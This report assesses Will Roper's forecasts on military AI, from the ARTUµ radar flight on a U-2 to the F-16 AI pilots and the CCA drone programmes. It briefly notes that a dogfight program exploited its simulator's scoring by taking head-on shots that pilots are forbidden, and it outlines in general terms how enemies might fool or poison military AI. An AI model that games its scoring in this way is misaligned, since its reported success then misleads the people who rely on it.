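# Will Roper's military-AI forecasts of 2019–2021 and how they turned out

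## Will Roper and the ARTUµ flight of December 2020

Will Roper ran acquisition for the US Air Force, which covers developing, testing and buying its equipment, from February 2018 to January 2021. In office he forecast that AI would soon share the cockpit with pilots, that the outcome of wars would depend on whose algorithms kept working, and that the Air Force could have a new fighter every few years instead of every few decades. On 15 December 2020, five weeks before he left, a laboratory responding to a challenge from him put an AI program called ARTUµ in charge of the radar on a U-2, a spy plane that first flew in 1955. The name is a pun on R2-D2, the droid in *Star Wars*, and Roper often called the program R2.

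Roper has two physics degrees from Georgia Tech and an Oxford doctorate in mathematics. Before taking the job, he was acting chief architect at the Missile Defense Agency from 2010 to 2012, according to *Dr. Will Roper*, his official U.S. Air Force biography. He then became founding director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon unit that looks for surprising new uses for existing equipment. There he started Project Maven, which tried out commercial image-recognition software on military work, as he recalled in *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He also started a drone project originally called Skyborg, a name he later reused for an Air Force programme of autonomy software that different drones could share.

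After leaving government, Roper started Istari, now Istari Digital, which makes software for digital engineering, the design and testing of systems in detailed computer models. Edwards (2023), in *Former AF Acquisition Chief Will Roper Debuts Digital Engineering Tech Company*, dates the company's creation to May 2022 and reports $13 million from investors including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A 2026 company statement, *Former AWS Chief Solutions Architect for the Worldwide Public Sector to Lead*, still lists Roper as chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in digital engineering when he makes recent remarks about it.

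Roper's acquisition post covered more than $60 billion a year and more than 550 programmes, from laboratory research through production to the upgrading of old aircraft. Congress votes the money, but the acquisition chief has a large say in which ideas get a contract. Unlike a professor or a columnist, Roper could order the thing he predicted, and with ARTUµ he did. A prediction that came true before January 2021 may therefore show little more than his authority, and the results after other people took over the budget are a better test. His knowledge of classified work should have made his forecasts more accurate, but he also had budgets to defend, which should have made them less so. He told CSIS that the money for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the programme for a new crewed fighter, was "slashed every year" in his time, and that keeping quiet about the programme had been unwise.

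Roper's wording often shows whether he was making a forecast or expressing a hope. Three days after the flight, he told reporters he was "confident" that the next fighter would carry an AI copilot (Defense Writers Group, 2020). In the same session, he said he aspired to a fleet in which every aircraft immediately learns from what any one of them encounters, as he said Tesla's cars do. He also expected R2 or something like it to fly the drones of Skyborg, a programme under his own authority.

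He made three predictions that are worth following up:

- AI copilots, meaning software that takes over some tasks in an aircraft that a human also flies, would become a regular part of military flying.
- War would become "algorithmic", with each side using AI, attacking the other's AI and repairing its own.
- The Air Force would buy small batches of new fighters in repeated competitions a few years apart, a plan he called the Digital Century Series.

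Each forecast falls into one of four categories. It *happened* if what Roper described exists in roughly the form and at roughly the time he gave. It *happened later or in another form* if the core of the idea arrived but with a different date, aircraft or arrangement. It *did not happen* if the date has passed, or the programme has ended, and nothing of the kind has appeared. It *cannot be tested* if it gives no date or event, or if it allows for every outcome. For example, Roper told the reporters that attacks on AI might always win, or might balance out against the defences.

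### The flight

The U-2 Federal Laboratory at Beale Air Force Base in California had five members, led by Major Ray Tierney, a U-2 pilot. According to Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021), Roper first asked them how fast they could update a U-2's software mid-flight, and they needed two days and 22 hours. In mid-November 2020 he asked for an AI copilot, and they had one in the air a month later. The base's account, the U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020), puts the challenge two months before the flight. Booz Allen, a contractor whose developers worked in the lab, said it took fewer than 40 days.

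The mission was reconnaissance during a simulated missile strike. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the pilot, whom the service identified only by the callsign Vudu, took off and then handed control of the radar to ARTUµ. ARTUµ needed the radar to search for enemy missile launchers, the pilot needed it to search for threatening aircraft, and ARTUµ decided who got it. Roper wrote in *Popular Mechanics* that there was "no pilot override", in a passage reprinted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020). A second computer program played the opponent and, by Roper's account, tried to thwart the search. Breaking Defense reported that the flight lasted two and a half hours.

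The missing override was deliberate. An Air Force spokesman said the purpose was "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". In *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, Kahn (2020) put this remark to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and spokesperson for the group Stop Killer Robots. Sharkey was not reassured, because the reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike, and he thought it a small step from there to software that directs the strike. The flight does not settle whether he is right to worry about where such work leads, since ARTUµ controlled no weapon and Roper wrote at the time that AI was still too easy to trick for the Air Force to build fully autonomous aircraft.

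Roper told the Defense Writers Group that ARTUµ had complete control of the radar and navigation, and of nothing else. Vudu flew the plane throughout, so "tactical navigation", the Air Force's phrase, probably means that the program worked out where to go and the pilot steered, though no official account states this explicitly. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* adds that ARTUµ had no control over the plane's other sensors, including the passive receivers that pick up enemy signals. This may have hurt performance, because crews often use those receivers to decide where to point the radar.

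### The breaker box

Roper compared the design to a breaker box, which can cut the power to one circuit in a house and leave the others on. On the U-2, the circuits were software containers, sealed units that engineers can add, update or cut off without touching the rest of the software. In September 2020 the lab had shown that a U-2 could run Kubernetes, a tool Google created for managing containers. ARTUµ's container gave it the radar and navigation and shut it out of everything else. Roper said a container "either cuts the power on or off and nothing in between". On a different mission, he said, a pilot flying through a dense field of enemy radars might choose to give ARTUµ control of the stick and rudder too.

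This isolation matters most to the official who has to certify that the aircraft is safe to fly. Engineers can't read a trained neural network line by line, as they can a hand-written program, because its behaviour depends on a great many learned numbers. If the network can interact freely with the flight software, the official has to consider what any possible output might do to everything else on board. If the network is isolated, the official only has to check that the isolation holds. Containers also avoid a good deal of regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after every change to make sure that nothing else has broken. Roper said the lab could not have got AI onto the U-2 without containers.

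He also argued that the design turns a safety risk into a mission risk, the sort that military crews weigh every day. This is only half right, because the design kept ARTUµ from flying the plane into the ground but did not guard against poor judgment with the radar. In a real war, using the radar to search for launchers while an enemy fighter closes in can kill the pilot, even if every switch is set correctly.

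A test flight is also easier to approve than routine use. Discussing another programme at the same session, Roper said that a test aircraft can fly on a waiver, under restrictions, while equipment for daily use has to go through full testing and certification. The Air Force had no such process for an AI "operator", and he said work on one was only beginning.

### µZero and the choice of where to look

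The µZero in Roper's accounts is MuZero, an algorithm from the London company DeepMind. DeepMind had no part in ARTUµ, and a spokeswoman told Kahn that the company learned of the project from the press. But *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) had described the method a year before the flight, and the lab modified an open-source algorithm.

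MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) built in, so it could compute exactly which position would follow from each move. MuZero starts without rules and learns a model of the game from play. The model has three parts:

- A representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a set of numbers, the hidden state: $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.
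- A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- A prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy (how promising each next action is) and a value (how much reward to expect from there on): $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

Training adjusts the three functions together, only to improve their predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so the hidden state need not resemble a chessboard or a map.

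MuZero picks a move by searching a tree of predicted futures. It follows a line of actions from the present state, favouring those that have turned out well so far and those that its policy rates highly but the search has seldom tried. At the end of the line it adds one new state and estimates its value. It then uses that estimate and the rewards along the line to update the average score of each action in it. The 2019 version did this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games, and chose among moves according to how often the search had tried each. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

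To use this on a radar, the lab had to turn operating the radar into a game. In simulation, ARTUµ scored points for finding targets and lost points if the enemy shot the U-2 down. An example with invented numbers shows how such scoring leads to a decision. Suppose ARTUµ earns 1 point for finding a launcher, and one sweep of the ground has a 0.30 chance of finding one. It loses 5 points for missing an air threat, which a sweep of the sky would be certain to catch.

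| Chance of an air threat | Points expected from hunting | Points saved by self-protection | Better use of the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | Hunt launchers |
| 0.10 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 | Watch the sky |

The switch comes at a threat chance of 0.06. With a penalty of 10 instead of 5, it would come at 0.03, so whoever wrote the scoring weeks before take-off strongly influenced ARTUµ's "final calls". MuZero also accounts for later effects, which this one-step sum leaves out. For example, a sweep that finds the sky empty makes it safer to spend the next few moments on launchers.

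The original MuZero method has two limits that matter in war. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it does not directly address games of hidden information, such as poker, and an enemy hiding missile launchers poses a similar problem. Its learned dynamics are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same imagined result. The lab's modifications may have dealt with these limits, but it has not publicly explained what it changed. It is also unclear whether ARTUµ ran a search in flight. MuZero played Atari well using its trained policy with a single simulation per move, which would have suited an aircraft that, as Tierney's colleagues complained, had only one processing board.

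### What the public record supports

Even the amount of training is uncertain. The U.S. Air Force reported over half a million simulated "training iterations", while Roper's figure in Aviation Week was more than a million simulated missions over several weeks. These may be counts of different things, and neither shows how good the program became.

The radar is a bigger gap. The War Zone pointed out that the U-2 does not normally carry an air-search radar, and could not tell which radar Roper meant. Aviation Week identifies it as ASARS, a side-looking radar normally used to image the ground, and says the pilot scanned the skies with it, but does not explain how. If the pilot's half of the search was partly notional, so was the trade-off that ARTUµ was there to make. Booz Allen's wording also suggests that part of the exercise was notional. Its press release has the AI "emulate control" of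 the sensors, and its *AI Enhances Decision Making in US Military Aircraft* calls the program a "proof-of-concept" and the mission "notional". That could be a press office's loose phrasing, but it is much weaker than Roper's "complete control".

Vudu said the AI's role was "very narrow" and that it did its tasks well, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by The War Zone. It is impossible to say how well, because neither the Air Force nor Booz Allen appears to have published a technical report or any performance figures, such as how many launchers the AI found or missed, or how it compared with a pilot working alone or a simple fixed rule for sharing the radar. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power, told Breaking Defense that the announcement gave too little detail to tell what limits the testers had set. He guessed that the opposing program was a known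 algorithm used as a benchmark, but if so, nobody has released the results.

The Air Force's claim to a first is also too broad. Aviation Week noted that an AI pilot from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had flown a General Atomics drone that October, and Booz Allen claimed only "one of the first known uses" on a US military aircraft. Giving a learned program authority over a working system on a plane flown by a human does seem new.

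Roper was franker about the technology in person than in the press release. He told the Defense Writers Group that putting an AI copilot in a military system was "simple technology in today's world", and described the flight as a starting point. He wanted to use ARTUµ on a real mission next. Shortly before he left office on 20 January 2021, he told Defense News that it had "a really good chance of making it into operations" by about that summer. It would first need more virtual missions, potentially millions of them, and a form of certification that the Air Force had yet to work out.

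## AI pilots after ARTUµ: crewed fighters and drone wingmen

Roper made his most specific forecasts about AI pilots on 18 December 2020, three days after the U-2 flight, when a reporter asked whether ARTUµ would fly on other aircraft. He told the Defense Writers Group that talks were under way, that he did not know which aircraft would come first, and that he would be "shocked" if it did not fly on others. He said that ARTUµ "or another Sci-Fi named equivalent" would fly the Skyborg drones, and that the Air Force was already prepared for that mission. He was also "confident" that NGAD's crewed fighter would have an AI copilot, perhaps ARTUµ itself.

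Roper expected the AI to have far more freedom in the drones than in the fighter. A Skyborg drone was to be attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in combat, so it would matter less if an enemy tricked its software. A fighter costs too much to risk that way. As Hitchens (2020) reported in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, Roper wanted the AI in the fighter to play a supporting role. Pilots would develop an instinct for when it was working well and give it more to do, then take the work back when it was working poorly.

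Some of these forecasts are much easier to fulfil than others. The one about other aircraft requires ARTUµ itself, but almost any software in almost any cheap drone would count as an "equivalent".

Roper had already put a date on Skyborg on 13 March 2019, when he first described the programme in public. He said he wanted "real, operational demonstrations within a couple years", according to Air Force Times' *Introducing Skyborg, your new AI wingman* (2019). Because he was in charge of the money, this was more a demand than a prediction. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the programme, gave firmer dates. It hoped to have Skyborg flying a prototype drone by 2021 and a "fighter-like aircraft" two years later, according to *USAF Plans For Its “Skyborg” AI Computer Brain To Be Flying Drones* in TWZ (formerly The War Zone). At the same conference, Roper said he might eventually want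 the AI "in my own cockpit", where it could take over in an emergency and act in ways the pilot knew from training with it. He was thus imagining a copilot that would grow out of the drone programme. TWZ wondered why he presented the idea as new, since Boeing's X-45A drone could already operate autonomously by 2003.

### What became of ARTUµ

There appears to be no public record that ARTUµ flew again, moved to another aircraft, or led to a successor that the Air Force has traced back to it. The lab had designed it to be transferred to other systems, according to AirlineGeeks' *US Air Force Tests AI on U-2 Spy Plane* (2020). Roper also hoped it would fly real missions by the summer of 2021, which seems not to have happened. The work may have continued in secret, since the U-2 is an intelligence aircraft, but the Air Force publicised the first flight so eagerly that six years of silence make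 success seem unlikely. On the public evidence, this forecast did not come true.

In August 2023 officials confirmed a plan to retire the U-2 fleet in fiscal 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Will Retire the U-2 in 2026*. In the meantime, they were using the U-2 to test equipment intended for the F-22 and F-35, including a processor with open standards that a sixth-generation fighter could also use. This work continues the lab's interest in software that can move between aircraft, but the officials did not mention ARTUµ.

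Congress has blocked earlier attempts to retire the U-2. The fiscal 2027 budget request would retire the last 23 by the end of that fiscal year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire*. The Air Force did not say what would replace them. U-2s had just contributed to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

### AI at the controls of an F-16

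The best-known AI pilots came from a different programme, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which began in 2019. ACE's software flies the plane, which ARTUµ never did. Teams outside the U-2 laboratory wrote it, and it had its first public success four months before the U-2 flight. ACE therefore did not develop from ARTUµ, but its results bear on Roper's broader forecast that AI would share the cockpit.

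That first success was the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s. A small company called Heron Systems had trained the winning program by reinforcement learning, in which the program flew an enormous number of simulated fights and adjusted itself towards whatever earned a higher score. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, five fights to none.

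The conditions favoured the software. Each fight was one against one, with guns only, and the program received its opponent's exact position and motion at every moment. A real pilot has to estimate these from sensors and eyesight, often with gaps and errors. Heron's program also did well with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In a simulator, nothing discourages a program from taking that risk unless its scoring penalises collisions. Roper grouped DARPA's simulator with chess and Go, as a game whose rules are fairly well understood, and thought real war would be far harder to turn into a game.

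ACE moved to a real aircraft in December 2022. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School, and its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. An AI program can also fly it, while safety pilots on board can take back control with a switch. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

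That month the AI flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to offensive ones. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. When DARPA disclosed the fights in April 2024, it said the safety pilots had not needed their switch during them, but it did not say who won. The tests are good evidence that learned software can fly safely close to another jet, but not that the five-nil result would hold up outside a simulator. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, rode in the jet at more than 550 miles per hour as the AI pursued a crewed aircraft, as Copp (2024) described in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

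A more recent experiment addressed one of AlphaDogfight's weaknesses by having AI programs work from a real sensor instead of in a simulator. In April 2026 the X-62A carried a pod with an infrared search and track sensor, which finds aircraft by their heat. The AI programs used its data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. An intercept means steering into a position from which a fighter could attack. The test was still fairly easy, because the target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The figure of 27 also counts intercepts carried out, so it doesn't show how often the AI failed.

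The Air Force has since extended the work beyond this one unusual jet through a programme called VENOM, fitting F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with equipment that lets AI fly them. The modified jets began flying in June 2026, at first only to test the added equipment. About a month later, an AI agent took control in the air while pilots monitored it from the cockpit, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

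These jets carry both a human and an AI, but their roles are the reverse of what Roper described. He wanted an AI that helps a pilot carry out a mission. In the X-62A and the VENOM jets, the pilot is there to keep tests of the AI safe, and much of what the engineers learn will go into aircraft with no pilot at all. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system that takes over and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground, but it doesn't count toward the forecast because it follows hand-written rules and predates his forecasts. Fighter pilots do not yet regularly fly with the kind of AI copilot he had in mind.

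### The F-47 cockpit

The fighter that Roper was "confident" about is now the F-47, which has not yet entered service. The Air Force says the F-47 will fly with AI-controlled drones, so its pilot will presumably direct them. But the drones carry their AI on board, and directing them does not require an AI copilot in the fighter.

Neither the Air Force nor Boeing, which builds the F-47, appears to have said publicly what AI, if any, the cockpit will have. A pilot in charge of several drones will probably need software to sort through the data they send, and that software could loosely be called a copilot. Roper described something more ambitious, with a control that lets the pilot decide how much of the mission to hand over. His forecast is still unresolved, and may remain so even after the aircraft is flying if the details are kept secret.

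### From Avatar to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The drones have come much further. They go back to the first Skyborg, Roper's project at the Strategic Capabilities Office. He told CSIS in 2024 that it became Avatar because the public affairs staff were uncomfortable with the original name. A fighter normally carries the sensors, the weapons and the person who decides. Avatar was meant to spread these across several aircraft, with cheap drones flying ahead of the crewed jets to scout or carry extra missiles.

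Roper had doubts about the popular phrase "loyal wingman". He argued that a cheap drone that can fly itself should be out in front taking the risks, not beside the pilot. He also wanted every drone to look alike on radar, so that the enemy would have to treat each one as if it might be armed or even be an F-35. Some senior Air Force officers thought this was a bad idea, partly because it would force them to rethink how they fight.

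In parallel, the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology programme to develop cheap airframes. One result was the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone that first flew in March 2019. The Air Force's Skyborg programme was to supply the shared software. Skyborg had little to do with ARTUµ. The contractor Leidos was integrating Skyborg's control system, and Aviation Week expected it to build on an earlier DARPA programme for drones that work together.

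Roper's statement that the Air Force was "ready" to fly this mission in December 2020 was premature. Skyborg's software had not yet flown a drone. In the week of the U-2 flight, a Valkyrie flew with an F-22 and an F-35 to pass data between them. Its communications equipment failed, probably because the rocket-assisted take-off had shaken a connector loose, and a second set on the ground had to pass the data instead.

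Skyborg's software first flew on 29 April 2021, when it controlled a Kratos UTAP-22 drone for a little over two hours from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The flight came 25 months after Roper asked for demonstrations within a couple of years, and it met the laboratory's target for a prototype. But it tested basic flying, and Roper had wanted an "operational" demonstration.

In March 2019 the laboratory aimed for Skyborg to provide an early combat capability "as early as 2023", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative* (2019). The general in charge of fighter programmes later dropped the commitment to have it by the end of fiscal 2023, Trimble reported in *U.S. Air Force Looks Beyond 2023 For Skyborg Fielding*.

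The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme then took over the idea. CSIS calculated in 2024 that the programme would spend more in two years than all its forerunners had spent in ten. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build competing prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, according to 吳 (2026) in Taiwan's Newtalk, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, which stopped test flights of that model for about six weeks, until General Atomics had a software fix.

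On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts cover the first three batches, and the service has not said how it will divide them between the companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The service plans for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink added a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If only about 150 are delivered by 2030, the companies would have to supply about 350 more in roughly two years.

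The autonomy software has its own contracts, and here Roper's influence is easiest to see. The Air Force calls the approach "software sold separately". It owns a common set of interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which every supplier must follow so that any of their programs can run on any of the aircraft. Skyborg rested on the same principle. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the competition works like this:

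- Six companies hold six-year contracts: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force can buy software licences from any of them during that time.
- Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for a first six-month contest to get their software ready for operations. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021.
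- After a second six-month round, the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first generation of CCAs by summer 2027.
- A supplier earns its full licence fee only if its software gives pilots what they need, judged partly on their own feedback.

Weapons tests have also begun. The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in July 2026, and on 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had fired one too, over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A's target existed only as digital data. It was the first CCA launch from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. Rogoway (2026) explained in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that carrying missiles inside keeps a drone harder to see on radar.

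Roper's forecast that AI would fly attritable drones has come true, but later than he predicted and with different software from ARTUµ and different aircraft from Skyborg's. No CCA is ready for combat yet. If the chosen software is ready in the summer of 2027, it will be about four years behind the laboratory's original target.

### What "semi-autonomous" leaves to people

The Air Force calls CCAs semi-autonomous, and a demonstration in October 2026 gives some idea of what that means. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives, which software on the drone interpreted and carried out, including manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. So the human chooses what the drone should do, and the software works out how to fly it. Roper described a similar role for pilots in 2019, when he said they would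 "quarterback" a team of planes.

It is less clear how much of the decision to fire is made by a human. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. Before the YFQ-42A's missile launch, the Air Force tested whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, which suggests that a person gave the order to fire. But the Air Force has applied the term "semi-autonomous" to the aircraft as a whole, and it has not said publicly which decisions the software may make in combat, for example if the enemy jams the link to the pilot. When Roper introduced Skyborg, he raised the question of whether an AI wingman could decide to fire, and said he wanted to "earn our way to that kind of problem" by testing.

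The number of drones per pilot is also unsettled. The October demonstration involved one drone. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Roper at CSIS, said that pilots had at first doubted they could manage six to eight drones as well as their own aircraft, but that those who had tried it in simulators loved it.

### From $3 million to almost $30 million

The drones' price has changed the most from the original idea. The Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft programme had a target of $3 million per drone, and Roper told CSIS he had hoped for a lower figure, closer to the cost of a small civilian aircraft. In 2024 Kendall said a CCA might cost about a third as much as an F-35. With F-35s at $80–100 million, Allen took that to mean $25–30 million.

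| Date | Aircraft | Price of one | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2010s | Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft | $3 million | Target |
| 2024 | CCA | $25–30 million | Estimate based on Kendall's remark |
| June 2026 | FQ-42A and FQ-44A (production models) | Less than about $30 million | Official ceiling; the exact price is secret |

Even if the true price is well under the ceiling, a CCA probably costs several times what the early planners intended, and general inflation explains little of the difference. It is also more capable, since it has to carry air-to-air missiles and survive near the front, which a $3 million drone might not be able to do.

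In 2024, Roper warned about this trade-off. He compared the ideal air force to a bathtub seen from the side, high at both ends and low in the middle. At one end are large numbers of very cheap drones, and at the other a few superb aircraft, such as stealth fighters. He feared that both would drift towards the middle, where an aircraft is too expensive to lose and too ordinary to change a battle. He said he had no inside knowledge of CCA and did not claim that this was happening there. He also said that a drone can be too cheap to be credible.

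The programme has drifted from Roper's own earlier standard. He told CSIS he had wanted something closer to a reusable weapon than to an aeroplane, but the FQ-42A and FQ-44A are plainly aeroplanes. Whether they have ended up in the bad part of the bathtub depends on how many an air force can afford to lose for each enemy aircraft or missile site they destroy, and no public test has measured that.

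He proposed designing the factory before the aircraft and accepting lower performance if that made production faster and cheaper. Anduril says it has used its full-rate production methods on the prototypes to find problems early. The Air Force's fiscal 2027 request includes $996.5 million to start buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). At $30 million each, that would buy about 33 aircraft if all of it were spent on airframes, so the Air Force will need either much larger budgets or much lower prices to reach 500 by 2032.

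## Algorithmic warfare: AI systems that attack and adapt to each other

Roper expected algorithmic warfare to go on forever, with each side attacking the other's AI and repairing its own. He told the Defense Writers Group that testers would look for ARTUµ's weaknesses, fix them, and then try to break the fixes.

The Pentagon already used the phrase "algorithmic warfare" for a tamer use of AI, image recognition. At the end of 2015 Roper decided that commercial image recognition was worth a military trial, Project Maven, and he asked the Pentagon's investment committee for $50 million. He told CSIS that people around the table crossed their arms because automatic target recognition had failed in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved the money anyway.

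Work enlarged the project on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it he told the new team to label data, develop or buy algorithms, and add them to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The first job was to spot objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The initial list had 38 classes of object, according to an official Department of Defense account. Maven grew to involve more than 3,000 people and, as Roper's interviewer at CSIS recalled, about $500 million a year at its peak. In February 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

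In the team's name, "algorithmic warfare" meant giving algorithms to analysts who had too much video to watch. The memo does not mention an enemy who attacks the algorithms, which is central to Roper's use of the term.

### "Too fragile" and "too powerful"

Roper was using the term in his own sense by June 2020. Janes' *US Air Force seeks hardened artificial intelligence algorithms to assist aircraft piloting* quotes him on a kind of algorithmic warfare "that has never existed, but will on the future battlefield". Six months later, three days after the ARTUµ flight, he told reporters that it was "here". This was an exaggeration, since the opposing program in that test tried to thwart the search for missile launchers, but the official accounts do not mention any attempt to corrupt ARTUµ itself. Roper was more careful in a tweet that week, reproduced in Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI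 to Operate the Radar on a U-2* (2020), which called for preparing people and AI for a "new era" of such warfare.

Roper worried because neural networks learn from examples which patterns go with which answer. A network can therefore fail on patterns its examples did not cover, and an opponent can search for those patterns. It may also give the wrong answer with great confidence. Roper thought war would expose this weakness far more than games do, because a program in a war between the United States and China would have to extrapolate from limited experience, and the enemy could exploit it wherever it extrapolated badly.

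Roper concluded that AI was "too fragile" on a bad day to have full control of an aircraft and "too powerful" on a good day to leave out. He compared the instinct pilots would need for AI to the one they have for stealth. They fly into radar coverage knowing that a badly maintained stealth aircraft is an easy target. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can measure how strongly an aircraft reflects radar before it takes off, but a pilot may have no sign that an enemy is fooling the AI until it makes a mistake.

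Roper said he did not know how the contest would go. Attack might always beat defence, in which case both sides would carry tools for confusing AI, and AI would matter much less in combat. Or attack and defence might balance, as they have with radars and jammers, and the more skilled side would have the advantage. Repairing and retraining AI is worthwhile mainly in the second case.

Roper told reporters he predicted that the Air Force would be pleased with its early success, stop keeping up, and find itself "fighting tomorrow's war with yesterday's AI". He also feared that a military that fell too far behind might never catch up, because AI was already speeding up AI development.

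### From combat data to a new version

To avoid being left with yesterday's AI, a military has to update its systems faster than the enemy can make them obsolete. Roper described parts of this process in 2020 and 2024. Together, his descriptions give six steps, most of which can stall.

1. **Aircraft collect data in combat.** Roper told CSIS that a pilot might send cheap drones into danger purely to gather data for retraining algorithms that the enemy had learned to defeat. The drones have to transmit what they record or bring it home, and the enemy will try to jam them or shoot them down.
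2. **The data reaches the engineers.** This takes radio links, storage and permission. Secrecy rules can hold up data that has survived everything else.
3. **The engineers retrain the AI.** Somebody has to establish what the sensors were really looking at. If the AI took a decoy for a launcher and the engineers train it on its own reports, it will learn the mistake again. An enemy who expects retraining can also stage misleading scenes.
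4. **Testers check the new version.** It may recognise the new trick and fail at something the old version did well. Containerization spares them from retesting the flight software, but they still have to test the AI's judgment.
5. **The update reaches every aircraft.** A channel that can improve a whole fleet at once can also damage it. When a reporter raised the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders had hidden malicious code in a company's software updates, Roper agreed that the Air Force's shared development systems were now a single target whose loss would affect many programmes. He wanted defences that assume an intruder has already got in.
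6. **The enemy notices and adapts.** Then the work starts again.

The total time needed to update the AI matters more than the speed of any one step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy changes its methods every 14 days. If the Air Force needs 5 days to answer each change, its AI is up to date for 9 days out of 14. If it needs 21 days, every update arrives after the enemy has dropped the method it was meant to counter. Roper thought the Space Force might have to update its AI faster than anyone else. Satellites have little fuel to spare for changing course, so an opponent can predict their movements.

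The U-2 laboratory tested the delivery step on 16 October 2020 by changing software on a U-2 in flight. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change On A Flying U-2* (2020), the first update was a container that wrote time-stamped lines to a log file. The second installed improved target-recognition algorithms in an application that Roper did not identify. The Aviationist pointed out that adding a container is closer to changing a configuration than to rewriting code. There is also no sign that the new algorithms had learned from data collected on that flight, so the test covered only the fifth step, not the harder ones before it.

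Roper wanted to update jets' software in flight for two reasons. Without updates, a crew that met an unexpected threat might have to abandon the mission. And software that stays the same for years gives an attacker, who may also be using AI, plenty of time to study it. In the far future, he said, a jet might have to update its software before it lands.

### The Advanced Battle Management System

Moving data between aircraft and engineers required a network that the Air Force did not have. Roper said that Maven had "hit the wall" because it lacked this kind of groundwork. His solution was the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). *The Great Experimenter* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) recounts that ABMS began as a replacement for the E-8C JSTARS, a converted Boeing 707 whose crew tracked the battle, and grew into what Roper called the "Internet of Military Things". Aircraft, ships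 and ground stations would send their data to shared cloud computers, where AI would suggest what to do. Roper also planned to connect ARTUµ to ABMS.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) that the Air Force had started ABMS without firm requirements, a plan for getting the technology ready, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the system. GAO warned that programmes with such gaps tend to run late, cost more and have trouble fitting their parts together.

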